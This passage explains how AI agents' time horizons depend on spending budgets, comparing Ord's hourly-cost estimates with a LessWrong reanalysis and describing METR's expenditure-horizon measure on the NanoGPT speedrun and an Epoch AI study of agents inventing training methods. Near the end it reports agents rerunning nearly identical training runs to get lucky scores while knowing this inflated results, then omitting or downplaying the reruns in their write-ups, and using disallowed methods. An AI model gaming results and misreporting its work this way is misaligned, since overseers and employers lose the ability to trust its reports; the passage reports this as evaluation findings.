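Waiting is the main thing that takes time but costs little. An agent uses no tokens while it waits an hour for a person's answer, although waiting for an experiment means paying for the computer that runs it.

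McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call to the model because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that level. Their larger budgets let the agent take more steps instead. In a run of millions of tokens, the record of earlier work becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the scaffold replaces older parts with a summary that the model writes.

To compare long runs with parallel attempts, the researchers divided the same total number of tokens among ten shorter runs. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only three to six points on the other three benchmarks. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. A company would get the full benefit only if it could cheaply tell which answer was right.

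Parallel attempts also help only when each one has enough tokens. Ten runs began to outperform one run with the same total budget at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the later models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If this trend continues, a longer horizon will increasingly require more time as well as more money.

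Many agents working in parallel could avoid the wait when a job divides into independent parts, such as the modules of a large program. But METR deliberately chooses tasks that are hard to divide. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A large team of agents could finish them all in an hour or less without having a longer time horizon than a single agent. Extra agents help less on a task such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

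### Publishing the whole curve

An agent's horizon depends on its budget. METR's headline figure is the horizon at one budget, which was 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5 and 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These differences matter little if each model's horizon has stopped rising much by the time it reaches its budget. METR notes that a single score is fine when extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure should otherwise take spending into account. The ranking of models can also change with the budget. On METR's token chart, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small budgets, as Ord points out, although differences in how the models count and use tokens may explain some of that.

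Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026) for replacing single scores with curves that show how performance changes with the amount of computing used. He says single scores hide trends in capability and safety, especially now that longer reasoning, better scaffolds and teams of agents can all turn more computing into better results. He also wants AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions for dangerous capabilities, to account for users who spend large but realistic amounts on computing.

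The safety argument is strong because an attacker doesn't have to keep to an evaluator's budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A company that tested the model only with the smaller budget could wrongly conclude that it was below a danger threshold. If the larger budget is expensive today, many more people may be able to afford it after prices fall.

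The main objection is the cost of testing, because although one run at $10 is cheap, a reliable curve needs many tasks and several runs of each, and the hardest tasks need the largest budgets. METR reduces this cost by doing one set of runs at the highest budget and recounting the results at lower thresholds to get the whole curve. This method may understate what an agent could do with a small budget. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. A curve also describes only one way of spending, so McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report alongside the curve the feedback, the number of submissions and the division between long and parallel runs.

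The evaluator also has to choose the units for the budget. Tokens aren't comparable between models, and a curve in dollars goes out of date when prices change. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests measuring the budget as a fraction of human cost, which is the cost ratio. If a person costs $120 an hour, an agent that spends $6 on a one-hour task and $60 on a ten-hour task has a ratio of 5% on both. If it has to spend $60 to succeed at the one-hour task, the ratio rises to 50%, and doubling the spending again would make the agent as expensive as the person.

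## Is agent work getting dearer per hour? Two readings of METR's data

Longer tasks usually take more tokens, so the cost of running an agent on a task at its time horizon should rise as the horizon lengthens. A company comparing agents with staff needs to know whether that cost is rising faster than the wages for the same work. Ord concluded from METR's data in December 2025 that agents were probably getting more expensive relative to people. In 2026, an analyst on the forum LessWrong examined METR's individual runs and found no such trend. The analyst estimated that a typical successful run near an agent's horizon costs about 3% of what a person would.

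The LessWrong method comes closer to what a company would pay for the tokens. But the 3% leaves out other costs, some of them much larger than the cost of the tokens.

### Ord's hourly cost

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost in terms of its 50% horizon:

hourly cost = cost of completing a task at the 50% horizon / length of that horizon

An agent's hourly cost is what it costs to do a task divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. An agent that finishes a two-hour task in ten minutes for $20 therefore costs $10 an hour, not the $120 an hour you would get by using the agent's own running time. Dividing the hourly cost by an engineer's hourly wage gives the cost ratio.

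When Ord asked people how the hourly cost was changing, some assumed that the total cost of a task stayed the same as tasks got longer, in which case the hourly cost would be falling exponentially. Others assumed that the total cost was rising exponentially too. If it triples every year while horizons only double, the hourly cost rises by half each year. Ord had some reason to suspect a rise. Over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold, though large efficiency gains had offset some of the added cost.

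To estimate hourly costs, he used METR's chart of the horizon each agent reaches at each spending limit. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of one. A one-hour horizon for $10, two hours for $20 and four hours for $40 are all on the same line, and cheaper lines are further to the left. He then marked two points on each agent's curve:

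- The sweet spot is where the curve touches the cheapest line it reaches, so it gives the agent's lowest hourly cost. Up to that budget, the horizon grows faster than spending, and beyond it more slowly.
- The saturation point is where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

Ord admits that his choice of one-tenth is somewhat arbitrary. He included the saturation point because METR's headline horizons are closer to it than to the sweet spot.

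| Agent | Hourly cost at a smaller budget | Hourly cost at or near its full horizon | Share of an engineer's $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13, for a 45-minute horizon | $120, for a two-hour horizon | 100% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, for a 1.5-hour horizon | 292% |

Agents' sweet-spot costs differed by a factor of 100, while their horizons differed by a factor of about 15. At both points, agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend came from lavish spending. He compared the trend to Formula 1 racing because it showed what was possible rather than what was practical, and he expected practical use to fall further behind it.

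He also listed several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend line, and the prices for OpenAI's models were approximate. If those prices were four times too high, GPT-5 would cost $30 an hour at its full horizon and o3 about $88, both less than the engineer. The upward trend would also weaken, because these two models have some of the highest costs in the data.

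The horizon estimates are also uncertain. METR (2026) warned in a January post that many people overstate their precision. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Dividing the same cost by each end of that range gives hourly costs that differ by a factor of almost five. Much of this error is common to the models because they are tested on the same tasks, so it affects the level of hourly costs more than the trend.

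By February 2026, Ord was describing his result more cautiously. He said in a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had found only "weak evidence of a noisy trend" (Tremlett and Ord 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*).

The economist Basil Halperin asked Ord what higher reliability would cost. Suppose an agent completes 70-minute tasks with 50% reliability for $100 each. Under Ord's half-life model, it completes one-minute tasks with 99% reliability, and he put the cost of each at one-seventieth as much, or $1.43. The cost per minute of task length is the same, but a company that needs 99% reliability can only give the agent very short tasks. Ord added that nobody knows the 99% horizon well, since METR's curve and Hamilton's differ on it by a factor of 20.

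### Bigger tasks or worse value

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected to Ord's reading in February 2026 in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He separates two reasons the cost of running an agent might rise. The agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more in human wages, or it may cost a larger fraction of what a person would be paid for the same task. Only the increase in that fraction has to stop, because eventually the agent costs as much as the person.

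Greenblatt expects an agent's best achievable horizon to grow roughly in proportion to its budget at first and then flatten. With a more capable model, the proportional growth continues up to longer tasks, so the agent reaches a longer horizon at the same fraction of human cost. He suspected most progress in 2025 was of this kind. One likely exception was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thought some of the key advances were in making good use of much more compute relative to human cost. His charts used made-up data, so they didn't show which kind of progress had happened.

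Ord replied that at the start of METR's curves, the horizon grows more than proportionally with spending. By eye, some horizons seemed to grow as the fifth power of spending or faster, so doubling the budget would lengthen the horizon at least 32-fold. He also noted that a new model can be cheaper than an old one at every horizon and still look worse on his own measure, the hourly cost at the saturation point. He wasn't sure what to make of this.

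In an example with invented prices, an old agent reaches a one-hour horizon for $10, and more spending doesn't extend it. A new agent reaches one hour for $5 and four hours for $80. At their limits, the new agent costs $20 an hour and the old one $10. But the new agent does one-hour tasks for half the price, and nobody has to buy the four-hour ones. The hourly cost at the limit can therefore rise while every buyer gets better value.

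Greenblatt also pointed out, and Ord agreed, that METR's curves probably understate what an agent could do on a small budget. This affects the sweet spots most.

The comparison also assumes that an hour of work is worth the same in a long task as in a short one. Ben West, who co-wrote METR's original study, questioned this in the Tremlett and Ord thread. He found it implausible that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, as a constant hourly wage implies. If long tasks are worth more per hour, a company could pay a rising hourly rate for agents and still profit. But it wouldn't pay more for an agent than a person would charge for the same result unless the agent was faster or better, so wages are still a reasonable yardstick.

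### What successful runs cost

METR publishes the data from its runs, including token counts for most. The LessWrong analyst multiplied each run's token count by the model's price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. The counts combine the tokens a model reads with those it writes, which cost more, so the analyst used the simple average of the two prices. For a model priced at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the average is $9. A run of 500,000 tokens would cost $4.50, or 1.9% of the $240 in wages for a two-hour task at $120 an hour.

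For each model, the analyst took the successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times its 50% horizon. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, these are tasks of about 95 to 155 minutes. The median cost ratio of these runs was about 3% for recent frontier models, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Using a wider or narrower range of task lengths didn't change this.

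At $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 for each hour of human work. An agent would spend $7.20 on a task at a two-hour horizon and $144 at a 40-hour horizon.

The analyst also checked whether a few expensive successes on long tasks were pushing the horizons up. Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. This is probably because agents complete few long tasks, and those are likely to be the ones that need little work, rather than because agents are more efficient on long tasks. Still, the falling ratio counts against the idea that agents reached longer horizons by spending more and more relative to wages.

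### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

In the reanalysis, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But GPT-5 needs a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours on a chart like METR's. The two figures differ because a horizon depends on tasks of every length, including some much longer than the horizon.

METR fits one curve to all of an agent's results. GPT-5 completes some tasks that take a person more than four hours, and these successes raise the curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. With a low spending limit, the long runs are cut off before they finish and count as failures. This shortens the horizon, even though the agent may do just as well on two-hour tasks. Once the limit was above $10, most of the further growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks of four to 16 hours.

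Suppose that every success costs an agent $5 for each hour the task would take a human. The agent has a two-hour horizon and completes about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, at $40 each. A spending limit of $10 per task covers every success on tasks of up to two hours. But the eight-hour successes cost more than the limit, so they count as failures, and the fitted horizon drops below two hours. Restoring the two-hour horizon takes a limit of $40. Ord's method divides that $40 by two hours and gets $20 an hour, four times the actual cost.

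The analyst calculated that this overstatement ranged from 9 to 64 times, depending on the model. One agent could therefore appear seven times as expensive as another with the same true hourly cost. With only a handful of models, that variation could create a false upward trend or hide a real one.

The range of 9 to 64 compares Ord's method with the median run, which makes the agents look somewhat cheaper than they are. If nine runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $21, the median is $1, but a company pays for all ten, an average of $3 each. The analyst reports that average costs were also much lower than Ord's method implies, so the choice of median explains only part of the gap.

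Prices are another reason Ord's figures are so high. The analyst repeated a simplified version of Ord's method with OpenRouter's prices, using the budget at which each model reached 95% of its full horizon, and got costs of $5 to $59 an hour. Although this method overstates costs, every model in the comparison cost less than half of an engineer's $120 an hour.

The reanalysis has the better method for finding what Ord wanted to know, the cost of completing a task at the horizon. His figures still measure how much a company must be prepared to spend on a single task to get everything the agent can do. They also show that the last part of a horizon is expensive to obtain, and a company that gives its agent only two-hour tasks has no reason to pay for it.

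### The horizon under a spending cap

If expensive runs had driven the growth in horizons, a company that refused to pay for such runs would have seen much slower progress. The LessWrong analyst tested this using an "affordable horizon", the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a human would cost.

The calculation uses two fitted curves for each model. One gives the chance of success at each task length, and the other gives the chance that a successful run comes in under the cap. Multiplying them gives the chance that both happen:

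P(success under the cap) = P(success) × P(under the cap, given success)

A single curve wouldn't fit because, as tasks get longer, agents are less likely to succeed, but their successful runs are more likely to be under the cap.

Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and METR's slope for GPT-5. If 90% of its successful runs are under the cap, it needs a 56% success rate to have a 50% chance of succeeding under the cap, and its affordable horizon is about 91 minutes. If only 75% are under the cap, it needs a 67% success rate, and its affordable horizon is about 51 minutes. If fewer than half are under the cap at every task length, the agent has no affordable horizon and drops out of the comparison.

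For models released after 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, a rate of 12-fold to 16-fold a year. This range covers caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of human cost, as well as no cap. At 80% reliability, the horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

A cap still shortens each model's horizon, though only modestly for Claude Opus 4, the analyst's example. If a cap halves every horizon and horizons double every three months, a company with that cap is always three months behind. Ord predicted that the delay would keep growing, which would require horizons to grow more slowly with a cap than without one.

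A cap also limits how much a company can lose on failed attempts. At the affordable horizon, at least half of attempts succeed and none costs more than the cap, so the token cost per success, averaged over many tasks attempted once each, is at most twice the cap.

| Cap, as a share of human cost | Limit for a two-hour task at $120 an hour | Highest possible token cost per success, as a share of human cost |
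|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $60.00 | 50% |
| 1/8 | $30.00 | 25% |
| 1/32 | $7.50 | 6% |

This makes the affordable horizon stronger evidence than the 3% figure, which counts only successful runs. But the tightest caps exclude the most expensive models, so the trend at 1/32 of human cost describes only the models cheap enough to qualify. It could stay steep even if other leading models were becoming poor value. That matters little to a company choosing among all available models.

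The true affordable horizons could also be longer, because the agents in METR's tests didn't know about these caps.

### What the 3% leaves out

The analyst's assumption of an even split between tokens read and written can't change the result much. Tokens cost $3 per million to read and $15 per million to write, so the true average price must be between those figures, and the analyst assumed $9. A ratio of 3% could therefore be as low as 1% or as high as 5%. METR had recorded exact costs for a few tasks, and the assumption matched them reasonably well.

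OpenRouter's prices could hide a small upward trend. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the older models in the data, OpenRouter charged $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $3 and $15. Using Anthropic's prices would halve that model's cost ratio and make newer models look slightly more expensive by comparison. The start of the trend is also uncertain because prices and token counts are missing for a few other old models.

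METR also used different scaffolds for different models, and some scaffolds use far more tokens than others. The analyst couldn't correct for this, but only a manyfold difference between scaffolds could create or hide a clear trend. METR's agents also weren't set up to save money, so some of the measured costs are probably higher than necessary.

Failures affect the level of costs more than the trend. At the 50% horizon, an agent fails once for every success on average. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the ratio of agent cost to human cost rises from 3% to 6%. If it costs five times as much, the ratio is 18%. The agent's tokens would cost as much as a person only if failures cost about 32 times as much as successes. When the analyst included failed runs in the median, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. It barely changed for most other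 models, and there was still no upward trend.

Counting only successful runs might also select the easier tasks at each length. This should matter less at the 80% horizon, where most runs succeed. Cost ratios there were still well below one and showed no upward trend, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive.

Which person the agent is compared with makes a bigger difference than any of these. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on the same issues. An agent that costs 3% as much as a contractor would therefore cost 15% to 54% as much as a maintainer paid the same hourly wage. If the agent also fails once for every success, and each failure costs as much as a success, the range becomes 30% to 108%, so the agent might save a lot of money or none.

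If a person checked the work twice, and each check took a fifth of the time a human would need to do the task, checking would add 40% of the human cost. The LessWrong estimate does not include this cost.

It also leaves out the cost of the computing that the work itself needs. METR (2026) found that experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs when agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. If tokens cost 3% as much as human labor and made up the other 10% to 30% of an agent's bill, the whole bill would be 10% to 30% of the cost of human labor. METR thinks its agents probably ran experiments wastefully, and a person would have needed to run some of them too.

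These omissions raise the cost ratio but don't necessarily make it trend upward. For example, a maintainer's advantage over a contractor makes every agent look more expensive by the same factor. Checking could create an upward trend if checking time grew faster than task length, but we can't tell from METR's data whether it does.

### Evidence since the reanalysis

The best agents' horizon has since grown to about a work week, but the evidence on costs hasn't kept up. Ord hoped that METR would plot hourly cost against release date. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, included no title on the subject.

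AISI estimates that token use grows with task length raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1, which provides some independent support for a flat or falling cost ratio. At a constant price per token, an exponent of 1 keeps the ratio the same for longer tasks, while an exponent of 0.7 halves it for a task ten times as long. An agent whose ratio is 3% on two-hour tasks would therefore have a ratio of about 1% to 3% on 40-hour tasks, or between $60 and $145 a task. That is a long extrapolation, and both AISI's estimate and the 3% figure favor the agents because they count only successful runs.

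Work that is too expensive when an agent first manages it may soon become affordable. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that all the models in Ord's comparison were state of the art when they came out. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Even if we accept Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3, at that rate the cost of the same work would fall to an engineer's $120 an hour in about six to eight months.

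The fast growth of METR's horizons during 2026 doesn't settle the dispute. In the Tremlett and Ord thread, Ord said he wouldn't be surprised if horizons kept rising partly through higher spending, since the problem might barely show up in a benchmark that leaves out cost. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward. Checking whether he was right about the spending would require the cost of the new results, and the capped horizons are the best evidence so far that he was wrong about it.

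If agents cost only 3% as much as human labor, companies could spend about 33 times as much on each task before reaching the human cost. The LessWrong analyst argues that any gains from doing so would add to the existing trend, so larger budgets could only bring long horizons sooner. For work that is easy to check, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives an illustrative figure in which eight times the computing doubles the horizon. At that rate, a 33-fold increase would lengthen the horizon about 3.2-fold, equivalent to five or six months of progress at the measured doubling times. Companies could make that jump only once, and many runs would gain less because they stall for reasons other than money.

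The lack of a budget in METR's measure has therefore made little difference on most of its tasks. METR says the omission matters less when agents stop improving at a cost well below a human's, and becomes important when an agent is still improving as its spending approaches a person's wages. Continued improvement is more likely on open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where a better score is always possible.

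## The budget at which people become the better buy

Open-ended problems don't take people a fixed amount of time, so the human labor has no fixed cost. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for these problems called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it.

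METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best agent had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, which would pay a researcher for 22 hours. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, mostly because nobody recorded how long the human contestants worked.

### One curve for people and one for the agent

Estimating an expenditure horizon requires two curves, one for humans and one for the agent, showing improvement against money spent. The human curve is based on the wages paid for past improvements. For the agent's curve, evaluators let the agent run and record its best result at each level of spending, including the cost of both its tokens and the compute for its experiments. Agents tend to do better than humans at small budgets and worse at large ones, as they did on RE-Bench and PaperBench, so the curves usually cross.

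In an invented example, people speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500. An agent speeds it up by 1.2% with the first $1,000, another 0.2% with the second, and nothing after that.

| Budget | Speedup from people | Speedup from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| $2,000 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| $3,500 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| $5,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The curves cross at $3,500, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

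The size of an improvement gives more information than a pass or a fail, so evaluators need fewer runs to tell two models apart than they do with a time horizon. The measure also makes the budget explicit for both people and agents. But it only works on problems with one agreed number to improve, and METR adds that progress should be fairly smooth. If people typically make one breakthrough after months without progress, both curves are hard to estimate.

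### Why a second run gains less

In the example, the first $1,000 spent on the agent gains three times as much as $1,000 spent on people. But running the agent three times would not triple its gain to 3.6%. METR explains why with its apple-picking model, in which the possible improvements are like apples on a tree and the agent can reach only some of them. The first run picks most of the apples within the agent's reach, so a second run has few left to pick, while a person can still pick the ones the agent can't reach.

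In this model, how well agents do relative to people depends on how much work agents have already put into a project, but not on how much people have. An agent can therefore be tested fairly on a program that experts have improved for years, but not on one that another agent has just worked on. An agent's expenditure horizon on a company's own project should also shrink as the company uses agents on it, until a new AI model can find other kinds of improvement.

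A company should switch from the agent to people before it reaches the expenditure horizon, as soon as the next dollar would gain more if spent on people. In the example, it should switch after the first $1,000, because the agent's second $1,000 gained only 0.2%, when people would have gained 0.4%. The first $1,000 bought a 1.2% speedup that would have cost $3,000 in wages, a saving of $2,000. If the company kept spending on the agent up to the horizon at $3,500, it would save nothing, because people would have given it the same speedup for the same money.

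METR calls this second measure the cost saving. On a chart, the company should switch from the agent to people where the agent's curve flattens to the same slope as the human one. This assumes that further improvements are no harder for people to find after the agent has taken the easy ones, which is true in the apple-picking model but may not be in a real program. METR thinks the cost saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to describe and estimate.

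The two measures are close when the agent achieves nearly all of its possible gain for very little money. If the agent in the example had gained its whole 1.4% for $100, its horizon would still be $3,500, and the saving would be $3,400. If an agent's curve goes flat before the crossing, its horizon therefore depends mainly on how much it can gain and only slightly on how much it spends to do so.

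### What a 1% speedup costs people

The contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until it predicts web text with a fixed accuracy. They may change almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, started in the speedrun and is now widely used outside it. But METR (2026) warned in an earlier note on the contest that training a model this small is probably very different from training one with over 100 billion parameters.

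The contestants were volunteers, so METR had no payroll data to use. It interviewed two of the most prolific, who had set 25 of the records in total, and asked about six records in detail. Those six took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. For one record, the contestant spent roughly three days trying about 30 ideas, of which one worked.

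METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussions behind each record and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1% speedup, but they tended to be low. For one record, the model estimated about seven hours, but the contestant reported 40, much of it spent reading before making a fairly small change to the code.

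For the six records from the interviews, the contestants' hours came to 1.58 times the model's estimates, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. The whole contest comes to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

The agreement between the interviews and the model's estimates is weak evidence, because METR used the interviews to correct the model. The correction factor also has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 2.62, so the price of a 1% speedup could be from $1,600 to $3,900.

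The true price is probably above $2,500. METR left out background thinking and conversation, which one of the two contestants estimated at about 500 hours across 18 records. That is 28 hours per record, on top of an average of 24. If the other contestant did as much, the price rises to about $4,700. Both figures also leave out the work of people who tried for a record and never set one, and of researchers whose published papers inspired some of the records.

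Early records cost only about $200 per 1% improvement, because contestants were mostly bringing in techniques that other people had already developed. From around record 19, the price held steady near $2,500 while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The contestants said their tools and intuitions improved as the remaining ideas got harder to find. METR doubts the price would stay flat over a wider range, so the human curve is only straight over a short one.

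### What the agents did with up to $10,000

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78, an 85.56-second time that a contestant had set in March 2026. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the 32 GPUs the agent used to test its ideas. The scaffold pushed the agents to keep going because they often declared themselves finished early.

Many of the agents' apparent gains were luck. Results vary a little between training runs, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by chance. For every claimed improvement, METR reran the solution at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which gave both models a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

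| Model | Speedup after rechecking | Expenditure horizon | Hours of human pay at $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | None | $0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 | 0 |

Opus 4.8's speedup is about 1.3 seconds. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have produced a speedup of 4%, or about 3.5 seconds, for $10,000.

The 22 hours are the amount of human work that $3,300 would buy, not a time horizon. METR finds the conversion a little awkward because so much of the agent's budget goes to experiments.

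The agent wasn't dramatically faster than a person either. If Opus 4.8 spent $10,000 evenly over five days, it reached $3,300 after about 40 hours of running continuously. A person would need nearly three eight-hour days to work 22 hours.

With one run per model, the $1,000 difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may not mean much. METR's error bands cover the noise in scoring each solution, but not the variation between runs.

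The starting point is a compromise. METR first tried a record from November 2024, but the models had information about later records. Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR set those runs aside and moved to record 78, where it saw no sign that any model had such information. But agents had already contributed some of the improvements by then, which left less for the tested agents to find. Training on the speedrun would also distort the results, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on it.

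### Which improvements the maintainer would accept

The human records had to satisfy the speedrun's maintainer, so a fair comparison should count only agent improvements that the maintainer would accept. METR asked for a review of the two best runs. The maintainer would have merged about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

The maintainer's favorite was a rewrite of how the program loads its data, which gained about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 found it by studying the timing of each step in its training logs. The rejected ideas included one from GPT-5.5 that stopped updating part of the model when it was very close to the target, and one from Opus 4.8 that kept training past the end of the schedule until the model reached the target. Each gained about half a percent, but the maintainer considered them brittle because they fit this one target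 too closely.

The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. Human contestants more often changed the model's design or the software around it, changes that are more likely to help with other models.

The headline horizons count the rejected ideas. Without those ideas, Opus 4.8's speedup is about 0.9% and GPT-5.5's is about 0.5%. People would charge $2,250 for the first speedup and $1,250 for the second, so the horizons without the rejected ideas can't be higher than those amounts.

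### How much depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons assuming that a 1% speedup from human labor costs $1,000 or $10,000 instead of $2,500. Dividing each horizon by the corresponding cost per 1% gives the percentage speedup at which the curves cross.

| Human price of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speedup at the crossing | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speedup at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
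| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 maximum cost of a run, so it depends on an assumption about how Opus 4.8 would have performed with a larger budget. The order of the two models also reverses at the lowest price.

METR argues that the speedup at the crossing should be more stable than the horizon, because the agent's curve is flatter than the human one. This holds when the human price rises from $2,500, since Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples but the speedup barely changes. When the price drops to $1,000, however, the speedup falls to an eleventh of its value at $2,500. If people really cost that little, the agents were good value only for the first $160 or less.

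The price is more likely to be above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out so much human work. At $4,700 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would be between $6,200 and $6,800 if all of its ideas count, and at most about $4,200 if only those the maintainer would accept count. The corrections for missing human hours and rejected ideas therefore partly cancel, and a few thousand dollars remains a reasonable estimate for this model on this problem.

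METR also counted the cost of computing for agents but not for people. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. Including computing would add little to the human price. The two contestants each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, or about $280 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of labor. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and they usually worked on a single GPU.

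Cheaper experiments would hardly have changed the agents' horizons, because the curves were already nearly flat. Halving Opus 4.8's costs throughout would have raised its horizon from $3,300 to at most $3,600.

Spending less on experiments would matter more for the cost saving. If experiments made up 70% to 90% of what Opus 4.8 spent to reach its horizon, its tokens cost $330 to $990, for a speedup that would have cost $3,300 in human labor. That is 10% to 30% of the human cost, compared with 3% on METR's time-horizon tasks. An agent that experimented as sparingly as people do, and still found the same improvements, would have saved the company most of the $3,300.

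All of these models are now old. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Even newer models have come out since. Even among the tested models, the horizon rose from zero for GPT-5 to $2,300 for GPT-5.5, so the July figures are probably a poor guide to what the best agents could do in December.

### Inventing a training method

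An agent can make small gains by adjusting an existing program, but much of AI research consists of finding a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a way to train a language model further after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

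The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Both agents started with a strong older method to improve on, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and part of its score came from things the task didn't allow. When Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and counted only the permitted part, the figure fell to 15%. That remaining gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

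Both agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 acknowledged there that its reruns had no other purpose. Sol's write-up left the reruns out, and Fable 5's gave them only a brief mention. Both write-ups described the new methods at length, though the methods had little effect. A company that used such an agent would have to pay a researcher to check all of its work.

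A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

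These results don't convert well into an expenditure horizon. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2.50, which puts Sol's experiments at $7,500, and SDPO cost its inventors $50,000. Sol would then appear to match the inventors, with 15% of the gain for 15% of the money, but a company that spent another $42,500 on Sol would have little reason to expect it to produce SDPO. A straight human curve makes sense for the speedrun, where progress comes in many steps of about a percent, but it would overstate the performance of an agent that achieved a fraction of a breakthrough's gain by copying.

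The speedrun is also unusually cheap to check. Forty runs of 85 seconds on eight GPUs take under eight GPU-hours, or about $20 at the same price. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a new method works on a frontier model. But METR expects some other research to be cheap to check, such as work on running models more efficiently, and developers can often try a new training method on small models first.

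Some research has no agreed score, such as the design of new AI evaluations, where Kinniment and colleagues got nothing useful from the models. On a task like that, people probably become better value at a budget close to zero, but nobody can calculate the figure as METR did for the speedrun.

### People working with agents

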